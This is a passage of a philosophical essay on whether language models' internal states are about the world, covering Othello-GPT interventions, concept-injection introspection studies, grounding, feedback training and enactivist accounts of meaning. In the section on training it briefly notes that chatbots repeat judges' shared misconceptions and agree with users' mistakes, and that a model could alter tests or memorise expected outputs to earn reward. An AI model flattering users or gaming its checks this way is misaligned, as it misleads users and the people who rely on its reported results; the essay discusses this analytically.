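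This supports the complaint about experimenters as receivers. The first team looked for the categories that a person watching the game would use, and needed a complicated probe to translate the network's categories into them. The network divided up the board in its own way, which suited its task better because the rules are the same for both players. The second team's labels are also human words, but they are preferable because they match what the rest of the network responds to, whether or not anyone adopts them.

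The interventions are better evidence than the probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a version of the network with a single layer, which suggests that the board is fairly easy to recover from the moves. Easily recovered information need not be information that a network uses. The altered boards are what justify saying that Othello-GPT used its record. (Whether that record is about a board or only about lists of moves is a further matter.)

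More recent experiments follow the use of information through several steps. Millière and Buckner describe work from 2025 on networks that had to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, as in simple algebra. These networks developed specialised parts that store values in the activations and retrieve them later, much as a computer program uses addresses in memory. Other researchers traced the parts of language models that connect a word like "what" with the later gap it fills, as in "What did she eat?" In such cases, one part of a network consumes a state that another part produces, and researchers can say what the consuming part does with it.

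### Asking a model about its own states

A person can use the thought of coffee to find coffee, and can also report having the thought. Language models often seem to report their thoughts too, but they learn from text in which people describe theirs, so a model could produce a convincing description whatever was going on inside it. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem by changing the internal states of the company's Claude models himself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) describes the experiments, which he first reported in 2025.

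For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations after a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern associated with the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one, and on some trials added the pattern to its activations. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about amphitheatres could infer the injection from its own words.

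Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one of the many failures, the reply after an injection of "ocean" was that there was no injected thought, followed by a remark that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also warns that most of the details in the successful replies, such as descriptions of how an injection felt, may be invented.

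In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it had been the model's own reply, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the earlier activations. This is good evidence that the model used the information in them, in a way that looks more like remembering an intention than choosing a verb.

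Other researchers soon ran the injection experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts and a smaller model, Gemma 3.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
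|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% or more | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

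The rates are not strictly comparable because the teams used different strengths and graded the replies differently. The last row comes from removing a direction in the activations that is responsible for refusing requests. The effect of this removal suggests that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and that this habit hides some of what they could report.

### What exactly does the model detect?

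An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used harder controls and found that, at many layers, their models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to report their own. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often at that layer, so some of the effect remains, but a tendency to agree with strange suggestions could account for a good part of the raw detection rate.

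When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think the right answers come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept. If they are right, the injected pattern influences the reply in two ways, but the model doesn't identify what the pattern is about in either case.

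Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models even detect changes to their activations. In Lindsey's design, every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injections on these trials too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

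Singh and colleagues add that a very simple rule could pass the original test. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew unusually large would detect many injections, but we wouldn't say that it had a thought about its own states. They also re-examined an experiment that had seemed to show a model's knowledge of its internal states, in which the model learned to sort sentences by labels that researchers had derived from its activations. A classifier with access only to the input did at least as well as the model. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

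The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 is more complicated than the simple rule. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later features, called gates, which normally make the model answer no. For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, pushing the activations in either of two opposite directions produced a report, so the mechanism is not just a push towards yes in one direction. It is also a product of the training stage that turns Gemma into a chatbot. Before that stage, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

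This circuit could still work like an alarm connected to many sensors, without representing any state as the model's own. But it does show that an internal disturbance can affect a report in ways specific enough for researchers to trace. These effects can also outlast the disturbance. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers applied the injection only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, and the model's later answers still showed signs of it.

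These experiments test whether a model uses information to produce a report. Although the reports are about the model itself, Lindsey explicitly does not claim that the results bear on the fourth reading, on which information is present to a conscious subject.

### Information that one part uses and another does not

Smaller models may not manage even that. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked each whether anything had changed. He measured how often an altered run got a more positive answer than an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007.

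A linear probe could still detect from the activations whether a run had been altered, with an accuracy of 95.8% in one of the models and 75% in another. A probe close to the output, just before the models began to answer, made no errors on new examples. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even for kinds of change that were not in its training.

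This is a very clear case of information that researchers can read in a model but that the model does not use, at least when it answers the question. It doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because most of those came from larger models and all of them from different tests. It also complicates the first reading. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the answer never varied, but the model's confidence in it was lower when there had been an alteration. On the same scale, its confidence scored 0.647 and its answer exactly 0.5. So we have to say which part of a system uses a piece of information and for what, and further training can change this.

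The cleaning robot passes the test of use. If someone overwrites its six memory cells with the position of another square, the robot drives there. An engineer could also find the charger's position in a log that the program writes but never reads, but overwriting that log would not affect what the robot does. Writing the charger's new square into the cells would get the robot to its charger, but this corrects a mistake only if the cells' function is to get it there.

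## Are a language model's states about the world or only about text?

Interventions can show that a language model uses a state to choose its next word, but they don't show what the state is about. A state that helps a model write sensibly about Paris might be about the city. It might instead be about the word "Paris" and the words that usually surround it, since most language models are trained only on text in the first and longest stage.

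The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a language model's states are only about text in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one of them itself. She notices nothing at first, because small talk follows familiar patterns. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no idea, since it cannot know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. They concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language, such as marks or sounds, cannot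 learn meaning, which relates that form to something outside language.

The prediction about the bear has not held up well. Chatbots can give reasonable advice about bears, partly because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, while the octopus had only two people's small talk. But better answers don't refute the point of principle, just as they didn't refute Searle, because the octopus could send excellent advice without anything having connected its word "bear" with bears.

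Bare text does reveal something about meaning, however. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes a simple network that learned from raw text to place "king" and "queen" roughly the same distance apart, and in the same direction, as "man" and "woman", although no label in the text marked these words as male or female. So if the octopus lacks something, it lacks the link between words and things.

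That link could be missing from the text a model produces or from the internal states that produce it. People often confuse the two. A printed guide to Paris is about Paris even though nothing inside the printing press is, and a frog's internal states may be about flies even though frogs don't write.

### Borrowed names

If an ant happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, the marks are not about Nero. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model differs from the ant because its words come from human text. They rely on a theory that Saul Kripke and others developed in the 1970s, on which a name refers to a person because someone once gave that person the name and others have passed it on. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but we can refer to him because our use of his name goes back to people who had met him. A model that picks up the name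 from human text might refer to him in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. The philosopher Steffen Koch has used Kripke's theory to argue that models do inherit the reference of names and some other terms.

Kripke added a condition that seems to exclude machines. A person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Grice's account of meaning also relies on a speaker's intentions. If models have no intentions, their sentences may seem to mean no more than the lines Putnam's ant traces in the sand.

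Even if a language model has no intentions, its words might still refer to things in the world. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine that a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a malfunctioning photocopier. Nobody means anything by the copies, but the name "Shakespeare" on them still refers to him. Similarly, a model without intentions would mean nothing by its words, but the words themselves could still mean something. The philosopher Jessica Pepp has also defended the idea that models can refer without intentions.

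### A library that invents names

Photocopied sentences get their meaning from the originals, but language models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these could also get their meaning from human writing, in defence of a view they call bibliotechnism. This view develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models, like libraries and printing presses, are technologies for passing on what people have written.

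They start with a program that copies single words at random from a stock of human text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, as a photocopy of the word would. But if it ever printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would have come together by chance. A second program takes a human sentence and replaces the names. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

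Lederman and Mahowald think that language models resemble the program that replaces names. Models must preserve more than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. They suggest that models preserve intelligibility, meaning that a reader of English could understand the text. As a rough test, they ask how a model's output depends on its training text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

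They then raise a problem for this view. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. A model can also draw a picture with typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

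Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with every obvious way that human intentions might still supply the reference. The model's builders may have intended its words to refer, but a different team could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user may have intended the new name to refer to someone, but a random generator could have produced the same prompt. Readers could supply the meaning, but then a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights might count as speaking English. They conclude that the new names are some evidence that models have their own beliefs and intentions, at least on theories that attribute such states to anything whose behaviour those states explain well.

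The picture may have a simpler explanation. English has ways of introducing names, such as "a triangle, which I will call Blip". If those words inherit their usual meanings, they may give "Blip" a reference even if no one intended it. Marion Starlight is a harder case, because much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the name definitely refers to Robespierre, something inside the model presumably picked him out before the model wrote the description.

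Grindrod thinks philosophers have applied the wrong theories to language models' outputs. They usually ask whether a model meets the conditions for having thoughts, when they could ask whether it meets the conditions for using a language. On Gareth Evans's theory of names, for example, some speakers know the person who bears a name and keep it referring to that person, while everyone else relies on them. A model could use names by relying on those speakers, even if it couldn't be one of them. On Millikan's theory, words have functions of their own because people kept reproducing them for the effects they had. Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful on both theories, and that their dependence on an existing language is no objection, since linguistic meaning normally depends on one.

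| Account | Source of the output's meaning | Is the meaning derived? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Earlier human uses of the same words | Yes |
| Bibliotechnism | Human words and the intelligible ways people combine them | Yes |
| Grindrod | An existing language and its practices | Yes, though not from any one speaker's intentions |
| Models have intentions | The model's own intentions | No, if those intentions are original |
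| Meaning requires intentions, and models have none | Readers, if anyone | Yes, if it has any |

Grindrod wants to show that a model's words could have meaning that isn't derivative in Lederman and Mahowald's sense. But a community of speakers still supplies that meaning, so it is derived in the usual philosophical sense. When a person says "Shakespeare", the word gets its reference from other speakers too, but the person also has thoughts about Shakespeare, and a model may have nothing comparable.

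### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad asked how symbols could get a meaning from something other than more symbols. A language model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question the vector grounding problem: can a model's vectors be about anything outside text, whatever people take them to mean? They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

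- **Referential.** A representation is linked to something in the world, as "dog" is to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor.** It is linked to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- **Relational.** It is linked to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative.** Two speakers work out a shared understanding of "dog" in conversation.
- **Epistemic.** It is linked to a store of information about dogs.

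Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding link representations to further representations, which leaves open how those link to the world.

They illustrate this with an imaginary implant that records everything people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers train a network on millions of people's recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so it would have all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could want. But it would be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text.

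Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that meaning needs a link to things. In 2022 they argued that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so a model that has learned enough of these relations can produce meaningful words without ever perceiving what they refer to. This view, which philosophers call a conceptual-role theory, works well for "and". Someone who infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and infers each of those from the combined sentence, has grasped more or less everything that "and" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model might master words like this from text alone. The theory works less well for "dog", because the word refers to animals and its role in inferences is only part of its meaning.

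### Why a matching pattern is not enough

The patterns inside language models often match patterns outside them. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes that computers use for them. The model then produced good codes for colours that were not among the examples. It also learned to name directions in small grids of typed characters, even after the researchers rotated the grids.

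But a match can't settle what a state is about, because matches are too easy to find. Suppose a network has eight states arranged in a ring, so that each is most similar to the states on either side of it. The ring matches the eight main points of the compass, but it also matches eight hues on a colour wheel or eight children holding hands in a circle. Even if we decide that the states stand for compass points, there are 16 ways to pair them that keep the same neighbours together, because any of the eight states could be north and the rest could run clockwise or anticlockwise. Patel and Pavlick specified the pairing for GPT-3 through examples they chose.

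A richer set of relations would leave fewer possible pairings. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, and something has to explain why a system has one that fits our world. They answer that at least some of the representations must be connected more directly to that world.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) gives relations a larger role but does not claim that they are enough. Rhee thinks an expression has a referential profile, which includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and ways of correcting mistakes, and that it is misleading to picture reference as a hook between one word and one thing. We can't inspect other people's private thoughts, so we judge what they are referring to by how they use these profiles, such as whether they can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. According to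 Rhee, human practice leaves traces of these profiles in text, and training turns the traces into numerical relations inside a model.

This fills a gap in the theory of inherited reference, because a chain of earlier uses doesn't explain how a model selects the right Paris in a given context. But Rhee holds that the resulting reference derives from what people do. Profiles may therefore explain how a model uses borrowed aboutness without giving the model any of its own.

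### What predicting text rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a more direct connection in a theory in the same family as Millikan's and Shea's. For a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Language models can meet the first requirement indirectly. People write about things they have seen and done, so text carries information about those things, and a model's states can carry it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us know about enriched uranium, which we have only read or heard about. Unlike a person, a model gets all its information through other minds, but that does not mean an interpreter assigned its states their meaning. The pigeons in the earlier example depended on a breeder, and their states could still be about the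 direction of home.

The second requirement is harder to meet. The first stage of training rewards only predicting text correctly. If a mountain is 2,100 metres high but almost everyone writes that it is 2,000, training will favour "2,000". A state that tracks the mountain's height predicts text no better than one that tracks what people write, and it does worse when what they write is false. So there is little reason to think this training selects for tracking the mountain. Grindrod adds that a model could presumably learn to predict text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

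Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that board games are an exception. A model that predicts legal moves does better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select states because they track it. Othello-GPT's record of the discs seems to be a good example. However, the list of moves determines where the discs are, so we couldn't use any game to distinguish a state that tracks the board from one that tracks a complicated feature of the list. Many of the training games also had no physical board, because a computer generated them by choosing legal moves at random. The record may be about a position in the abstract sense in which a chess problem is, which is quite different from being about physical things like dogs or mountains.

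Training a model on images might help show whether its states are about the Othello board or only about the list of moves. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on images of boards as well as lists of moves. Its predictions improved, and its internal representations became more robust. If the same state responds to a position whether the model receives it as an image or a list, the state more plausibly represents the position than either format. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model given images may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selects for something more.

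They also suggest that a prompt with a few worked examples can give a model a function that lasts for one conversation, since learning from examples resembles further training in some ways. The standard of success in this case seems to belong to whoever wrote the prompt.

### Truth or approval?

After the first stage, developers usually train a chatbot on people's judgements. People rank several of the chatbot's answers to the same prompt by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In the classic version, a second network learns to predict these rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights using the predictions as rewards.

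Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is the clearest way for a language model's states to come to be about the world. If the judges prefer true answers, training keeps the states that help the chatbot give them, because those states carry information about the facts. Their function is then to carry that information, and they misrepresent the facts when they fail to do so. Like the beaver's splash, they don't need to be very accurate.

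Grindrod finds it odd that a step as marginal as further training could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models wrote impressive text before they had it. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar objection. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that further training has become increasingly central to what models can do. In any case, impressive performance is the wrong test for a theory based on history. Swampman talks as well as Davidson, but according to such theories his words and thoughts are initially about nothing. Someone who accepts this can hardly object that two models with similar abilities might differ in what their states are about.

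A more serious problem is that judges reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. Suppose they rank answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 10 of them. If their errors are random, a model cannot predict them, so it does best by always giving the true answer, which wins approval on 90 questions. But if the errors are misconceptions the judges share, a model that repeats them and otherwise answers correctly wins approval on all 100. Training will then favour states that track what the judges believe. Chatbots are known to agree with their users' mistakes, which suggests that this happens in practice.

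As with the frog, several things lie along one causal chain: the facts, the judges' beliefs, their rankings, and the second network's predictions. But a fact can affect a chatbot's reward only by affecting a judge, while a fly feeds a frog regardless of what anyone thinks. Where judges are usually right and their errors follow no pattern, training seems to have selected states for tracking the facts. Where judges share mistakes, it is more accurate to say that training selected states for tracking what judges will accept. The argument from human feedback may therefore succeed for some of a model's states and fail for others. Some states may also have contents that match no human concept, a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously because models learn in such unfamiliar ways.

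It is also unclear how far these functions extend, because judges rank answers about only a small fraction of the subjects a model can write about. If the training improves a general ability to retrieve facts, that ability might set the standard by which a state about an obscure village counts as wrong, just as a bee's dance can be wrong at an angle no bee has used before. If the training only corrects particular habits on familiar subjects, it sets no such standard for a state about the village.

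Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. A model might get a reward when its program passes a set of tests or when proof-checking software accepts its proof. No judge's opinion affects the reward, so a popular misconception can't distort it. But a model that altered the tests or memorised the expected outputs would get the same reward as one that wrote a working program. Proofs and programs are also text, so this training may select for tracking mathematics and software but do little to select for tracking physical things such as dogs and mountains.

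Training a model to control a robot can connect its states to physical objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching an already trained language model to a robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about, because no training connects those states to what the robot does. They contrast this with recent systems from Google and the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on images, language and the robot's movements together. If such training preserves a state because it helped a gripper close around cups, the state was preserved for its effect on actual cups rather than its fit with anyone's description of them.

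Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding is relevant, but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A reader of the summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote for a philosophy blog asked what distinguishes a language model from an ordinary industrial controller, since people also adjust the controller's settings until it works. There may be no difference in kind. If trial and error shaped a controller's states because they carried information about an oven's temperature, a theory based on selection should grant those states a very simple content, as it does for the frog's states. That will seem absurd to anyone who thinks that aboutness requires a mind, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly separate having content from understanding or being conscious.

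Suppose the cleaning robot filled its six memory cells by reading its owner's messages about where the charger was. If it had learned to do this because doing so helped it reach the charger, there would be a good case that the cells were about the charger, even though the information came from text. If it had learned only to predict the owner's next message, the cells would more plausibly be about the messages.

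## Must the information matter to the system's own survival?

Training can give a network's internal states functions of their own, but the network is not harmed when those states fail. A frog, by contrast, will starve if it snaps only at pellets. Some philosophers and biologists think aboutness depends on this difference. In their view, a state can carry information for a system only if the system has something at stake, and every living thing has its own existence at stake.

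### Computers that don't care

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains the phrase with one of his examples. A dog frightens a woman's pet rat, which bolts up the inside of her jeans. She can't move without crushing it, so she sheepishly takes the jeans down in public. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland thought a translator had to appreciate the woman's embarrassment to choose the right one, and that this required a sense of self that events could hurt.

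Language models can now translate stories like this one and explain why people find them funny. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) identified two gaps in Haugeland's reasoning. A program might understand embarrassment without simulating the processes behind it, or it might simulate those processes without being embarrassed. Either possibility could account for what language models do.

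Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, distinguished two arguments against thinking machines. The first is that they will never behave as if they understood. The second is that, however well they behaved, they would lack some inner quality such as caring, and a system with no stake in what it says is only making noises. Haugeland expected the first argument to hold up better, but so far it has held up worse. He also saw a weakness in the second argument, which takes for granted that computers are cold. If a robot seemed ambitious, affectionate and easily offended, we would need a test of whether it really cared, and he did not have one.

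Embarrassment is a sophisticated way of caring, and most animals probably never feel it, so a theory of how aboutness first arose needs a simpler kind of stake.

### Sugar as food

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are distinctive because they make themselves. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". A cell, for example, continually regenerates the molecules that do the regenerating. Bishop and Nasuto point out that a clock or a computer, by contrast, relies on someone else to make and arrange its parts.

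Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim in a straight line for a second or so, tumble, and set off again in a random direction. They tumble less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so on average they move towards higher concentrations. According to Thompson (2011), they do this because sugar is food for them, and more of it is better than less. A sugar molecule is food only if some organism can live on it. Philosophers of the enactive school, including Thompson, use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism's efforts to keep itself going give its surroundings a significance they would not otherwise have.

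Thompson follows the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo in holding that self-production alone does not explain this. A cell that only keeps producing itself until something stops it is either alive or dead, so no survivable condition is better for it than another. The cell also needs what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to monitor its self-production and regulate it when conditions get worse. Because of this addition, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) find the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading.

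Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem with some independence from the metabolism it regulates. That independence may also make mistakes possible, although this is an inference from their account. A bacterium senses chemicals with receptors on its surface, so a substance that fits the receptors but provides no energy can lead it away from food. If the bacterium could detect sugar only by digesting it, such a substance would not affect where it swam.

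This account differs from theories that derive functions from past selection. If lightning assembled a bacterium by chance, sugar would be food for it immediately, because the bacterium would starve without it. Swampman would also have needs from his first breath. But needing something is different from having a state that is about it. He would need oxygen even if nothing in him registered how much there was.

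It is also unclear why the account needs self-production. A hurricane keeps itself going by drawing energy from warm water, yet few people would say that warm water is good for the hurricane. Enactivists can reasonably answer that a hurricane does not monitor its condition or do anything about it. But this answer makes regulation the important factor, and machines can regulate themselves. The enactive view therefore needs a separate argument that regulation counts only in something that also produces itself.

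### Finding out that something is wrong

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard held that a system must be able to detect its own errors, and he tied this ability to self-maintenance. If a frog's mistake is only a mismatch with what benefited its ancestors, the frog can't detect the mistake or use it to correct itself or learn.

His solution was to treat representation as anticipation. As Bishop and Nasuto explain, a state represents the world by anticipating what further interactions the world will allow. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is, in effect, set up for conditions to keep improving. If the sugar concentration falls instead, the bacterium tumbles. It only has to respond to the difference between what it was set up for and what happened, without comparing an inner picture of the sugar with the real sugar as an outside observer might.

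Engineers can build this kind of error detection without giving a machine a stake in its own survival. The cleaning robot's program could check for a charging current ten seconds after the robot reached the recorded square and, if there was none, mark the record as wrong and start a search. Bickhard would probably reply that this only detects a mismatch with what a programmer wrote, and that a mismatch is an error for the system only if it threatens the system's self-maintenance. His demand for error detection would then depend on a stake in survival, so it would not be an alternative to one.

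According to Bishop and Nasuto, Bickhard holds that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system. This differs from saying that it is correct if what it anticipates happens. If a frog anticipates something it can swallow and then swallows a pellet, the anticipation comes true, but the pellet does nothing to keep the frog alive.

The demand is also too strong if it applies to every state. Someone who believes that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died is either right or wrong, although nobody will ever find out which. The demand is more plausible if it requires only that a system be able to detect some of its errors.

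### The case for metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto think that only something like metabolism can give a system a stake. Hunger makes an animal look for food, but it also matters to the animal's living body without anyone having to assign it that significance. They call robots without such needs "tin-can robots", and argue that better sensors and more complex behaviour would not give these robots a stake. Their main concern is consciousness, but they say the same about meaning.

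As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a network of living rat neurons. The neurons grew on a grid of electrodes, which delivered signals from the robot's sensors and passed the neurons' responses to its motors. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough, and that the missing element was the metabolism of a whole organism. The first conclusion is fair, but the second does not follow. The culture also lacked a brain's structure, most of its neurons and the experience of growing up as a rat, any of which might explain the result.

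Bishop and Nasuto also rely on the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism differs from a mechanism in being closed to efficient causation, meaning that its own activity produces and repairs everything that makes it work. His former student Aloisius Louie proved that this closure is all or nothing. Bishop and Nasuto infer that adding parts to a machine can never produce it, just as stacking bricks can never reach the Moon. However, an all-or-nothing property can still result from many small steps. Pieces of string tied end to end form a closed loop only when the last knot is tied, and life presumably developed from nonliving chemistry. Even if no machine ever achieved closure, Louie's proof would not show that a state must belong to a closed system to be about something, because the proof concerns how living things are organised.

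The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued for a related link between life and consciousness. In his view, the brain constantly makes predictions, and the most basic ones are about the body and help keep it alive. This need for self-regulation extends to individual cells, which must keep renewing themselves. A computer's programs are not tied in this way to keeping its hardware in existence. If Seth is right, we have less reason to expect conscious computers, but a system that isn't conscious might still have states that are about things.

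### Counting the bits that matter

The arguments so far are about whether a system has a stake. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed a way to measure how much of a system's information bears on that stake. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that it needs to keep itself in existence. They wanted a definition that did not depend on evolutionary history or a goal chosen by an outsider, so that it could apply to a newly made synthetic cell as well as a frog.

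Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a period of time, τ. They then use a viability function, V, to measure how well the system is maintaining its own existence at the end of that period. For V, they choose the negative of the system's entropy. This value is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states and low when its probabilities are spread over many. Living things occupy very few of the states their matter could be in. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones, so a bacterium with high entropy is almost certainly dead.

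The next step is to scramble the correlations between system and environment, leave everything else alone, and see what happens to V. The difference is the value of the information:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments.

| System | Period | How to scramble | Result | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks in fields | 1 year | Swap the rocks between fields | They are no more likely to crumble | Very low |
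| Hurricanes over the Caribbean | 1 hour | Move each to another stretch of warm sea and cool air | They last about as well as before | Low |
| Birds that have hidden food in a forest | 1 year | Put each bird in a random place | They can't find their food, and more of them die | High |

A hurricane needs warm water, but any warm water will do, so it loses little when it no longer matches its particular surroundings. A bird that hides food in a forest, however, relies on its memory matching that forest to find the food again.

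The value of the information measures how much a system would lose without any of it, but not how much of it mattered. Suppose an animal knows which of two places has food, and its brain also has 1,000 bits of information about things that don't affect its survival. Only 1 of its 1,001 bits matters. To find that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information selectively. A function φ sorts the states of the environment into groups. The intervention preserves the system's information about which group the actual state is in, but removes its information about differences within each group. Of all the groupings that leave viability unchanged, they find the one that preserves the least mutual information. That amount is the amount of semantic information.

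### Five places to look for food

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, food is equally likely to be at any of five sites in a row. A simulated agent starts at site 3 with perfect information about the food's location, which it stores as a target. It moves towards the target and eats as soon as it is at or next to the food's site. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a "death" state of high entropy, from which it has almost no chance of returning.

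Because the five sites are equally likely and the agent's information is perfect, the mutual information is

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

If the food is at site 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, whichever of the three its target is. Scrambling the differences between these sites costs it nothing. It still has to distinguish site 1 from site 5, and both from the middle, or it may go the wrong way and starve. That leaves three groups, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the information that matters is

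−(1/5 log₂ 1/5 + 3/5 log₂ 3/5 + 1/5 log₂ 1/5) ≈ 1.37 bits

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of 1.37 to 2.32, about 0.6, the agent's semantic efficiency. They also measure viability in bits, and scrambling all the information lowers it by about 22.1 bits after five steps. This is an average of about 9.5 bits of viability per bit of information. They compare this with the minimum energy that physics requires for acquiring each bit. A bit that leads the agent to a hamburger provides many times that energy.

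The method also assigns a content to each of the agent's states, namely the probabilities that the state gives for the environment once the meaningless correlations are removed. If the target is site 2, the content is a one-in-three chance that the food is at each of sites 2, 3 and 4. The agent records one exact site, but by this definition the record means only that the food is somewhere in the middle.

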